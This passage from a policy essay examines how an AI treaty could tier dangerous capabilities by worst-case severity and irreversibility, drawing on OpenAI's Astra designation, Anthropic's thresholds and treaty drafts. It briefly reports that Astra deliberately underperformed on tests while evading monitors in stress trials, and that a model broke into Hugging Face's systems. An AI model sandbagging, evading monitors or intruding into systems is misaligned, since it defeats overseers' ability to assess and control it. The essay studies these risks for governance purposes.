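| Cloning a voice | Bottom | Bottom |

In the table, the worst case for each of the first three capabilities is assumed to be severe enough for the top tier. Adjusting the tiers would remove the most dangerous of the useful capabilities from the top tier and leave mainly capabilities with few customers.

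Adjusted tiers have a good record of securing agreement among states. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and chemical companies supported it, which they would be unlikely to have done if it had closed their phosgene plants. Adjusted tiers are also easier to comply with, because a company can work out its duties from its tier without applying for exceptions.

But companies know most about how useful their products are and gain most from exaggerating it. The historian William McAllister has described how manufacturers and their home governments pressed for lighter controls on sedatives and tranquillisers when states negotiated the 1971 drug convention. AI companies could also influence the result by increasing their sales. Suppose a capability moves down a tier once its legitimate market exceeds $10 billion a year. A company with sales of $8 billion could cut prices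 and sign up customers quickly to pass that mark. The duties would become lighter just as more people, including more criminals, gained access.

Under fixed tiers, sales growth would not change the classification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a small example of this approach. Laboratories use saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, in diagnostic tests. States normally have to report a transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical 30 days ahead. Saxitoxin has stayed on Schedule 1, but since 1999 states have been able to send up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic use and report the transfer when it happens.

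AI companies already run their own licensing schemes. In October 2026 Anthropic combined its programmes for defenders into three levels of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*. OpenAI acknowledges that limiting its Astra model's hacking abilities will also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

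This burden on honest users is the main weakness of fixed tiers. Suppose 10 million people use a model, 1,000 of them are criminals, and a filter stops 99% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. The filter would stop 990 criminals and about 100,000 honest users. Those users could apply for a licence, but a volunteer who maintains free software may have no employer to vouch for them, and a small laboratory in a poor country may have no national office to apply to.

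Controls on painkillers show how uneven licensed access can become. Morphine is legal for medical use everywhere, subject to permits and record-keeping. A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reported in 2017 that low-income countries received 0.1 of the 298.5 tonnes of morphine-equivalent painkillers distributed worldwide each year. Poverty and fear of addiction contribute to this gap, as do rules that small clinics cannot manage.

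Lobbyists would also target the licences. That does less damage than lobbying over tiers, because a company that wins easier access for hospitals still has to test its model and protect the weights from theft, while one that wins a lower tier may escape both duties.

Fixed tiers also cannot work if the top tier is a complete ban, since there would be nothing to license. They depend on someone controlling access, so a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer license it.

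The choice between adjusted and fixed tiers probably depends on whether society could recover from the worst case. If it could, as with most fraud, adjusted tiers are simpler and mistakes can be corrected. If it could not, a growing market is a poor reason to relax the duties, and fixed tiers are worth the extra paperwork.

### Counting the benefits directly

Both designs treat usefulness as a reason for exceptions. Some critics of precaution would go further and count benefits in the same units as harms, because withholding a useful capability can also cause deaths. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.2 million a month. A capability that made the next such vaccine available a few weeks earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives.

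In this example, the biology model whose plausible worst case was 8 million deaths also helps doctors save 5,000 people a year. Licensing keeps 90% of that benefit and removes 90% of the risk. The table shows lives saved minus expected deaths per year, for two estimates of the chance of the pandemic.

| Policy | Chance of 1 in 10,000 a year | Chance of 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | 5,000 − 800 = 4,200 | 5,000 − 8,000 = −3,000 |
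| Licensed access | 4,500 − 80 = 4,420 | 4,500 − 800 = 3,700 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Licensing is the best option if the chance of the worst case is between about 1 in 14,400 and 1 in 178. Regulators could therefore choose it even if their estimates differed by a factor of 50. A severity-first ranking would correctly put the capability in the top tier but could not show that a ban would cause thousands of deaths. But the result depends on how well licensing works. If licensing removed only 30% of the risk, open access would be better than licensing at a chance of 1 in 10,000, and a ban would be better at 1 in 1,000.

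Opponents reply that nobody can estimate the benefits well enough to use them this way. The figures on software flaws support this objection. Microsoft fixed thousands of flaws in 2026, but a fix prevents damage only if someone would otherwise have exploited the flaw. By mid-October, the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its list of flaws that attackers were known to use. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been harmless, or defenders may have fixed them in time, and the benefit would be much larger in the second case.

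Harms are at least as hard to estimate as benefits, so the difficulty of estimating benefits is a reason to treat both alike. OpenAI's "net new" test, if applied to benefits, would count only those that people could not get from a safer system. It would exclude much of the benefit that companies claim for their most dangerous models, but it would fully count a vaccine that no other tool could have produced in time.

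The other objection is that some people would bear the risk without sharing the benefits. A drug company and its patients would receive most of the benefits of the biology model, while a pandemic would also kill people in countries that never had access to it. A total of lives saved and lost doesn't show this difference, and nobody can compensate the dead. But under a ban, some patients would die waiting for a treatment, and they did not agree to that risk either. States could make the exchange fairer by opening licences to laboratories in every member country on equal terms and sharing any resulting vaccines, though this would not help if the worst case were extinction.

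## Whether severity can be judged before a capability exists

Ranking capabilities by severity requires assessors to be able to rate the worst-case harm, and if that harm is irreversible, they have to rate it before any AI system has the capability. Sceptics doubt that anyone can judge how dangerous a system will be before it is built, and they are right about some parts of that judgement, though mostly wrong about one.

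### Three judgements in one

An assessor who says that a future capability could kill 8 million people has judged how bad the outcome would be, whether the capability could cause it, and what defences will exist by then.

The engineered virus in the earlier example infects 800 million people and kills 1% of them. An assessor can estimate that damage without knowing anything about AI. Epidemiologists understand how respiratory viruses spread, and COVID-19 is a recent case, with about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the WHO's estimate. An assessor in 2015 could have rated such a pandemic almost as well as an assessor today.

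It is much harder to say in advance whether an AI model could help someone make the virus, because that depends on which laboratory steps the model turns out to be good at. Future defences are hard to predict too. In the example, a timely vaccine cut the deaths from 8 million to 800,000, and nobody in 2026 knows how quickly factories will be able to produce vaccines in 2031.

The first answer depends mostly on slowly changing facts about the world, such as how closely people live together and how much they rely on electricity. A moderate error in it often leaves the severity level unchanged, whereas an error about what the model can do might change the estimated deaths from 8 million to none. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it is hard to anticipate what will be needed far beyond the current frontier of AI. That is a good reason to distrust early answers about systems and safeguards, but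 a much weaker one to distrust early answers about pandemics.

The severity of a harm isn't always easy to judge. Extinction is easy to rate because no other outcome could kill more people. An attack on a power grid is harder to rate because the damage depends on how long the power stays off and which other services fail as a result, and there are few precedents.

### Karnofsky's tripwires

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was an early attempt to answer all three questions. A tripwire is an AI capability that could pose a serious risk of catastrophe and should therefore trigger strong, possibly costly precautions. Karnofsky wanted companies and governments to agree on these precautions beforehand and to delay an AI system if the precautions were not ready.

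He looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, that had a plausible route to harm, and that no cheap measure could make safe. They also had to pose a "nontrivial" chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" chance of causing more than $10 billion. He proposed six tripwires.

| Tripwire capability | Basis for the damage estimate |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars |
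| Raising several states' chemical or biological weapons programmes to the level of top experts | Natural pandemics, which an engineered weapon could exceed |
| Raising a middling state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Past breaches, whose cost he could not quantify |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | NotPetya, at about $10 billion |
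| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | No figure, but possible harm to elections |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | No figure, though some people fear extinction |

The estimates are well supported only for the pandemic cases. A single attack like NotPetya would reach the lower damage limit without clearly exceeding it, so Karnofsky had to assume that such attacks would become far more common. He conceded that the case for very high damage was probably weaker for both hacking tripwires than for some of the others. Yet less than two years later, hacking became the first area in which an OpenAI model reached the company's highest threshold. Capabilities do not arrive in order of severity, so drafters can't leave the less certain cases until last.

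Karnofsky accounted for future defences by requiring that the damage stay high even after society had seen the capability and responded. AI-assisted fraud might fail this test, because banks would react to the first incidents by improving their detection. He noted that controls on DNA synthesis could greatly reduce the danger from biological weapons, but still thought it prudent to prepare for a capability that appeared suddenly in "the world as it is".

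He described the list as a sketch and expected judgement calls to play a large role, since nobody had yet published an in-depth threat model for any of the six. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, he later led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy.

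### Working back from a disaster

Before a capability exists, assessors can use Meta's method of working back from a catastrophe. They find out what has stopped people from causing the catastrophe and ask what ability would remove that obstacle. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers the main obstacle to be scarce expertise, held by perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of those specialists. The team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from top programmes.

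Anyone can write such a threshold without knowing how the future model will work, but the threshold is only as good as its account of what has stopped attackers. If they have failed mainly because they lacked equipment or patience, a model that replaced the specialists would add little danger. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to fit the threat better. Working backwards also can't identify catastrophes that nobody has thought of.

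### Reference events

A reference event is a past disaster used to judge how severe a future one could be. Anthropic limits the same threshold to weapons that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Negotiators might agree on a reference event more easily than on a number of deaths, because every government has its own records of the pandemic.

The comparison to COVID-19 is still ambiguous. The pandemic killed millions of people, cost trillions of dollars and closed schools for months. A chemical attack could do comparable economic damage with a hundredth of the deaths, and Anthropic does not say whether such an attack would count.

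Past damage also depends on the defences in place at the time. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so it cost $10 billion partly because companies were slow to install updates in 2017. The worst event on record is also not the worst possible one. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima was larger than the past tsunamis its sea defences were designed for. No past event can serve as a reference for extinction or a permanent loss of control.

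### Human stand-ins and precursor abilities

Researchers can study the effect of an ability before any model has it by having a person play the model's part. Karnofsky suggests asking novices to carry out safe laboratory tasks that are as hard as the steps in making a weapon. Some would get advice from a human expert by message, as they might from a future AI system, and the others would get none. The difference in success between the two groups would show how much an expert-level AI adviser might help.

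He cites the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s as a precedent for tests of this kind. The Livermore nuclear laboratory in California asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, and within about three years they had a credible design. Livermore learned something about proliferation this way without waiting for another country to build a bomb. The method suits AI systems that resemble human experts, but it works less well for a system that finds software flaws faster than any person, because nobody can stand in for that system in a test.

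Precursor abilities are skills a model would need before it could do something worse. OpenAI's models solved 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI then warned that coming models might reach "High", the lower of its two thresholds. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that another had reached the upper threshold, "Critical". The precursor did give warning, but it left little time to negotiate a treaty.

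A model that fails one of these easier tests almost certainly can't do the harder task, but a model that passes may still be far from doing it. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could practically run. For a weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through the whole of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that the model had it.

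Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's models had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, meaning that the scores could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Even tests that work well measure skill rather than harm, so a score on a hacking challenge doesn't show how many hospitals would close after an attack.

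### Experts, and dangers that nobody can describe

Expert judgement fills the gaps that the other methods leave. Karnofsky recommends combining the views of specialists with those of people with a good forecasting record. But experts improve through feedback, and there is none for catastrophes that have never happened. Many of the people who know the most about advanced AI also work for the companies that build it.

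Survey evidence can be loose, because a single unclear answer can matter when the survey is small. Anthropic, for example, asked its own staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. METR's reviewers wrote that one respondent had never directly answered that the chance was below 50%, and they expected Anthropic to make this clear in its report.

All these methods need someone to describe the harm first. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considered what to do with a danger that is no more than a possibility. In a 2004 paper on nanotechnology he proposed four considerations for deciding which mere possibilities deserve attention:

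- whether the uncertainty is greater on one side of the choice than on the other;
- whether the activity is new, since people have more experience of the effects of old ones;
- whether anything limits the effects in space or time;
- whether the activity disturbs a complex system in balance, such as the climate, that people may be unable to restore.

The first consideration rules out many far-fetched stories. A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war, but so might a decision not to build it, and nobody has a reason to think either choice is more likely to do so. The example of the translation system that garbles a message between nuclear powers is similar, since human interpreters make mistakes too.

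A system that designs viruses rates badly on all four criteria. It introduces organisms that have not been through natural selection, nothing confines their effects to one place or year, and the balance between people and their diseases is hard to restore. Voice cloning is also new, but banks and police can usually limit the damage from each fraud.

An assessor can use Hansson's considerations to justify putting a capability on a research list before anyone can describe how it could lead to a disaster, but not to determine whether the disaster would kill a thousand people or a billion. The considerations also give an unclear result for automated AI research, because a country that holds back may face unknown dangers from a rival that does not.

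### OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra model

OpenAI's definition of Critical hacking ability is the best test so far of a threshold written in advance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, written when the company had no such model, gave two ways to reach that level. A model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's guideline was to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls.

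Sixteen months later, Astra came close enough for the definition to matter.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
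| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers at first |

Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

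The two-week pause in training was a response to a separate incident in July, in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. The finding of 7 August led to a narrower pause of only the Astra work that did not yet meet the new rules. On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of those tasks were still on hold. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

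OpenAI therefore slowed down, but it is unclear whether it followed its own guideline, which called for a halt until the company had specified Critical-level safeguards. In its announcements, OpenAI described many new controls but did not say when it considered that specification complete. The company had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still describing a revision as future work.

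Substantial evidence supported the designation. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Google's V8 browser software that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a single file, and it gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

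Even so, OpenAI had to use judgement in making the designation, because the expert trials it describes cover one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI was also judging its own model. In August it had said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's abilities, but its announcement of the designation includes no results from them.

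OpenAI had thus described a dangerous ability before it existed, specifically enough to recognise it before release. The company had not predicted when the ability would arrive, but a threshold can be useful without such a prediction.

Future models may be harder to place in a tier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately perform badly in tests without the company's monitors detecting it, in trials that pushed it to evade them. OpenAI saw no general tendency to misbehave, and found Astra more likely than its predecessor to respect security limits. But testers still have to trust that a model is performing as well as it can when they judge whether it has crossed a threshold.

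### Why Astra leaves the severity forecast untested

OpenAI had also forecast how much harm the ability could do, writing in 2025 that a model able to find and use flaws in all software "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors", who might hack military or industrial systems. Astra's arrival shows that a model can have this ability, but it is little evidence of whether such a catastrophe could happen.

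If no catastrophe occurs while OpenAI's safeguards are in place, that will not show that OpenAI exaggerated, because the forecast concerned what could happen if attackers had the full ability. So far, OpenAI has tried to prevent that by restricting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and training the model to refuse harmful requests. The model refused 91.5% of the attempts in one set designed to get around its safeguards.

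Three months is also too short. Suppose one analyst thinks that if everyone had free access to Astra's full abilities, the chance of an attack costing over $200 billion would be 10% a year, and another thinks it would be 0.1%. Even if everyone had had that access since September, the first analyst would have put the chance of no such attack in three months at 97.4%, and the second at 99.97%. The absence of an attack would therefore hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

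A successful precaution makes the forecast behind it harder to check. Researchers can test parts of the forecast more safely, such as by letting a model attack a copy of a power station's control system while engineers try to keep the station running. But no customers or hospital patients depend on the copy for electricity, so the test can't show how much harm an attack on the real station would cause.

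Developers still disagree about how severe the harm from cyber operations could be. Anthropic had assessed these operations without making them a formal category, and it removed its references to them when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It did not explain why, but Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to think such risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. In April, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to a chosen group of companies over fears about the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two decisions are compatible if Anthropic considers the harm serious but short of catastrophic, which would put it at odds with OpenAI.

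The severity of hacking was hard to judge before the capability existed, and it is still hard to judge now. This weakens the claim that assessors can rate outcomes early, but it weakens the case for waiting even more. If states had postponed their judgement until a model reached the threshold, they would have learned what the model could do, but little more about how well power grids and hospitals could withstand an attack.

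### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic reached one of its thresholds in November 2026, on the basis of a forecast. The threshold concerns AI that does AI research, which could produce many other dangerous abilities in quick succession. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

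The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, meaning two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, together they bring a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the change, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

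Anthropic had trouble settling on this definition. Its March 2025 policy had two thresholds, one for automating the work of a junior researcher and one for dramatic acceleration. It replaced them with a single threshold in February 2026 and revised that in April and again in July, when it admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". In July it also decided not to count a case in which AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of progress that feeds on itself.

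Measurement was just as difficult. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR examined a private version of the company's report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

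METR separately estimated for October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range extends both below and above the threshold of 2, the estimate cannot establish which side of the threshold the company is on.

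On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

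A good reason to let expectations count is that a threshold that required observation would probably have taken effect too late. Anthropic noted that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a new model's test scores show faster progress, the research behind that model is months old. In its first filing, in October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

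But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw more than the public did, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said that publishing this material could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but it leaves states to rely on the company's word, and a company that wanted to avoid the duties could just as easily have said it expected less acceleration.

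Those duties are fairly light. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research and to have at least one outside reviewer examine its reports. It only recommends the strictest measures, such as protection against theft by the strongest states, and will not commit to adopting them on its own. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

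Nobody has a severity estimate for the automated research threshold comparable to the one for biological weapons. Anthropic worries that all the other threats it lists could develop very quickly, so the severity depends on which of them arrives first. Karnofsky called the most extreme of these dangers speculative and highly debatable, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify preparing for them. Assessors could reasonably put automated research in the top tier on that basis, though they would be relying on a long chain of events that no one has seen.

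### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, divided models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The company defined the first few levels in detail and left the later ones undefined until it knew more. It promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third.

Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in matching groups. Two months later, it treated Claude Opus 4 as level 3 without having publicly defined level 4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated.

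The February 2026 revision went further by dropping the practice of specifying safeguards for future levels, which the company now calls "overly rigid". Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

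Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to foresight. It said that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any single company to implement, and that governments had become less interested in AI safety. It also argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Williams and Freund broadly accept this argument, but they worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the old system gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold met, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause.

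A treaty with fixed tiers would give every developer, and every state that hosts one, the same incentive, and it would be strongest where the evidence is most ambiguous. When the evidence on biology was ambiguous, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Both companies acted voluntarily and could have read the same evidence the other way.

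Anthropic's retreat does not count against rating outcomes early, because the company's trouble was with specifying safeguards years ahead and deciding whether a model had crossed a line. It kept its capability thresholds and still uses COVID-19 as the measure of a catastrophic weapon. Its judgements about severity have lasted longer than those about tests and safeguards, partly because the damage a pandemic does depends little on how AI develops. A less reassuring reason is that no AI-enabled catastrophe has happened that could have proved them wrong.

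## How a treaty could write severity and irreversibility into its listing criteria

Drafters who want to act on early judgements of severity have to decide what assessors must find before listing a capability, how strong the evidence must be, and how a listing ends. Some European and international rules already include the extent of a harm, or how hard it is to undo, in their listing criteria.

### Listing rules already in law

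The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and lists them in an annex. Under *Article 7*, which applies from 2 December 2027, the European Commission can add a use if it falls within an area the annex already covers and is at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission must consider 11 criteria. One is "the potential extent of such harm", including its intensity and its ability to affect many people. Another is whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the technical solutions available.

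The reversibility criterion barely distinguishes between harms. The Commission can add a use only for harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and such harm "shall not be considered" easy to reverse. A discriminatory job rejection and a fatal medical error therefore both count as hard to undo. The article also doesn't rank its criteria, which include how widely people use a system, whether it has already done harm, and the "magnitude and likelihood" of its benefits. The Commission could therefore list a use with common, mild harms and leave out one with a rare, severe harm.

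The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more useful wording. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool, released in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats a risk as hard to reverse if its effects last and would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to put right, or if they can never be undone. This definition allows for degrees, so an assessor could compare the effort of clearing a computer worm with the effort of ending a pandemic.

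But irreversibility is only one of six "contributing" characteristics in the code, which also include speed and the potential for chain reactions. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, but it need not be irreversible. The code names, without ranking them, four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

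The *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* comes closer to what a severity-based schedule would need. It covers toxic chemicals that resist breaking down, travel across borders and build up in living things. A chemical normally counts as persistent if its half-life is more than two months in water or six months in soil. Chemists can measure half-life in a laboratory before anyone knows how much harm the chemical has done.

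Any state can propose a chemical. A review committee checks it against screening criteria, prepares a risk profile, and decides whether the chemical is likely to have "significant adverse human health and/or environmental effects such that global action is warranted". Under Article 8, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding." The committee then studies possible controls and their social and economic effects, and the conference of the parties decides "in a precautionary manner" whether to list the chemical.

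This order keeps the danger separate from the cost of controlling it, unlike the chemical weapons schedules, where usefulness is one of the listing tests. The convention also applies to chemicals that do not exist yet, because states that screen new pesticides and industrial chemicals must aim to prevent the production of any with the characteristics of persistent pollutants.

The committee has to find the harm "likely", a requirement that would cause trouble if drafters of an AI treaty copied it. A capability with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of leading to a pandemic would fail that test, although rare disasters of this kind are the main reason to rank capabilities by severity.

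### Three proposals for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that defines superintelligence by the severity of the harm it could cause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* applies the term to any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft bases its restrictions on computing power. Under thresholds that MIRI calls best guesses, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit that the Future of Life Institute proposed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from a new international agency, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

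This draft uses the severity of worst-case harm to justify the treaty as a whole, but not to distinguish between models. A medical model and a hacking model trained with the same amount of computing power would be treated the same unless two thirds of the agency's council voted for an exception.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional" treaty that would use computing power only as a first filter. Government AI safety institutes would set the computing threshold and test every model above it at intervals during development. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and if they determine that it does, states would have to pause its development. This leaves a gap when the evidence is unclear, because the institutes might be neither convinced that the risk is acceptable nor able to determine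 that it is not. Scholefield and colleagues mention loss of control and malicious use as grounds for a pause but do not define how severe an unacceptable risk must be.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise companies and governments rather than treaty drafters. They propose grading severity in bands, such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100, and combining it with likelihood. Most of their thresholds depend on what a model can do. For example, a model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, the scientific literature and technical manuals.

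They would also set each line early, at a "substantial" increase in risk, to leave a margin before the increase becomes "severe". For models whose weights a developer plans to publish, the line might be halfway to the level of a human expert. They suggest drawing it earlier for weapons of mass destruction than for hacking, because physical defences are often slower and more expensive to build than software patches. This reasoning is close to an argument from irreversibility, since it depends on how fast people can respond.

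| Proposal | How it uses severity | What triggers the duties |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity | Number of operations in training |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Pauses models that pose an "unacceptable" risk, without a figure | Computing power, then the institutes' tests and judgement |
| Raman and colleagues | Grades harms in steps and combines them with likelihood | Mostly tests of ability, with a safety margin |

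### An illustrative criterion with two axes

None of the three proposals sorts capabilities by both severity and irreversibility. The criterion below does, but it is only an illustration. No state or organisation has proposed it, and its numbers are invented.

A capability would go on the schedule if someone documented a causal pathway from it to one of the outcomes in the first table. Assessors would assume that attackers had unrestricted access to the capability, and would add up the harm it could do in a year. The pathway would have to:

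- identify who would cause the harm and what they cannot do without the AI system;
- give the evidence for each step;
- count only the defences that exist on the day of the assessment;
- name a finding that would break the pathway.

| Severity level | Deaths and grave injuries | Or damage | Or, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 9,999 | $1 billion to $100 billion | |
| 2 | 10,000 to 999,999 | $100 billion to $10 trillion | |
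| 3 | 1 million or more | Over $10 trillion | The lasting end of free elections across a continent |
| 4 | Extinction | | Permanent loss of human control over the future |

Every level values a casualty at $10 million, so counting dollars instead of people cannot raise a capability's level. Each level spans more than a factor of ten because three tiers need only a few dividing lines.

The other axis, irreversibility, measures what people could still do once the harm had begun. Deaths are irreversible, but they don't count on this axis because the severity level already includes them.

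| Severity level | People could contain it within 30 days | People could contain it later | Nobody could contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom tier | Bottom tier | Middle tier |
| 2 | Middle tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
| 3 | Middle tier | Top tier | Top tier |
| 4 | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | Top tier |

Irreversibility can therefore raise a capability by one tier. In the top tier, building or releasing a system with the capability would require an international licence. The middle tier would require notification, outside testing and protection against theft, and the bottom tier would leave the capability to national law. If assessors put the yearly chance of the worst case below 1 in a million, the capability would move down one tier.

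### Where reasonable assessors would disagree

For autonomous attacks on hardened systems, OpenAI's trials of Astra have already provided evidence for the early steps of the pathway to harm, so the dispute is about what happens after the break-in. A sceptical assessor might expect engineers to restore a damaged power grid within days, at a cost of $200 billion, which would put the capability in the middle tier. A cautious one might expect attackers to wreck large transformers in several countries at once. If replacements took more than a year and a million people died before then, the capability would be in the top tier. The assessors might also disagree about whether repairing a grid counts as containment when the attackers still have the model and can strike again.

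The tier for help with novel pathogens depends on vaccines. In the earlier example, 800,000 deaths with a timely vaccine is level 2, which puts the capability in the middle tier, while 8 million deaths is level 3, which puts it in the top tier. The rule about existing defences favours the top tier, because the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public and factories took longer to make enough. Assessors would not have to settle whether a pathogen could cause extinction, since the tier would be the same either way.

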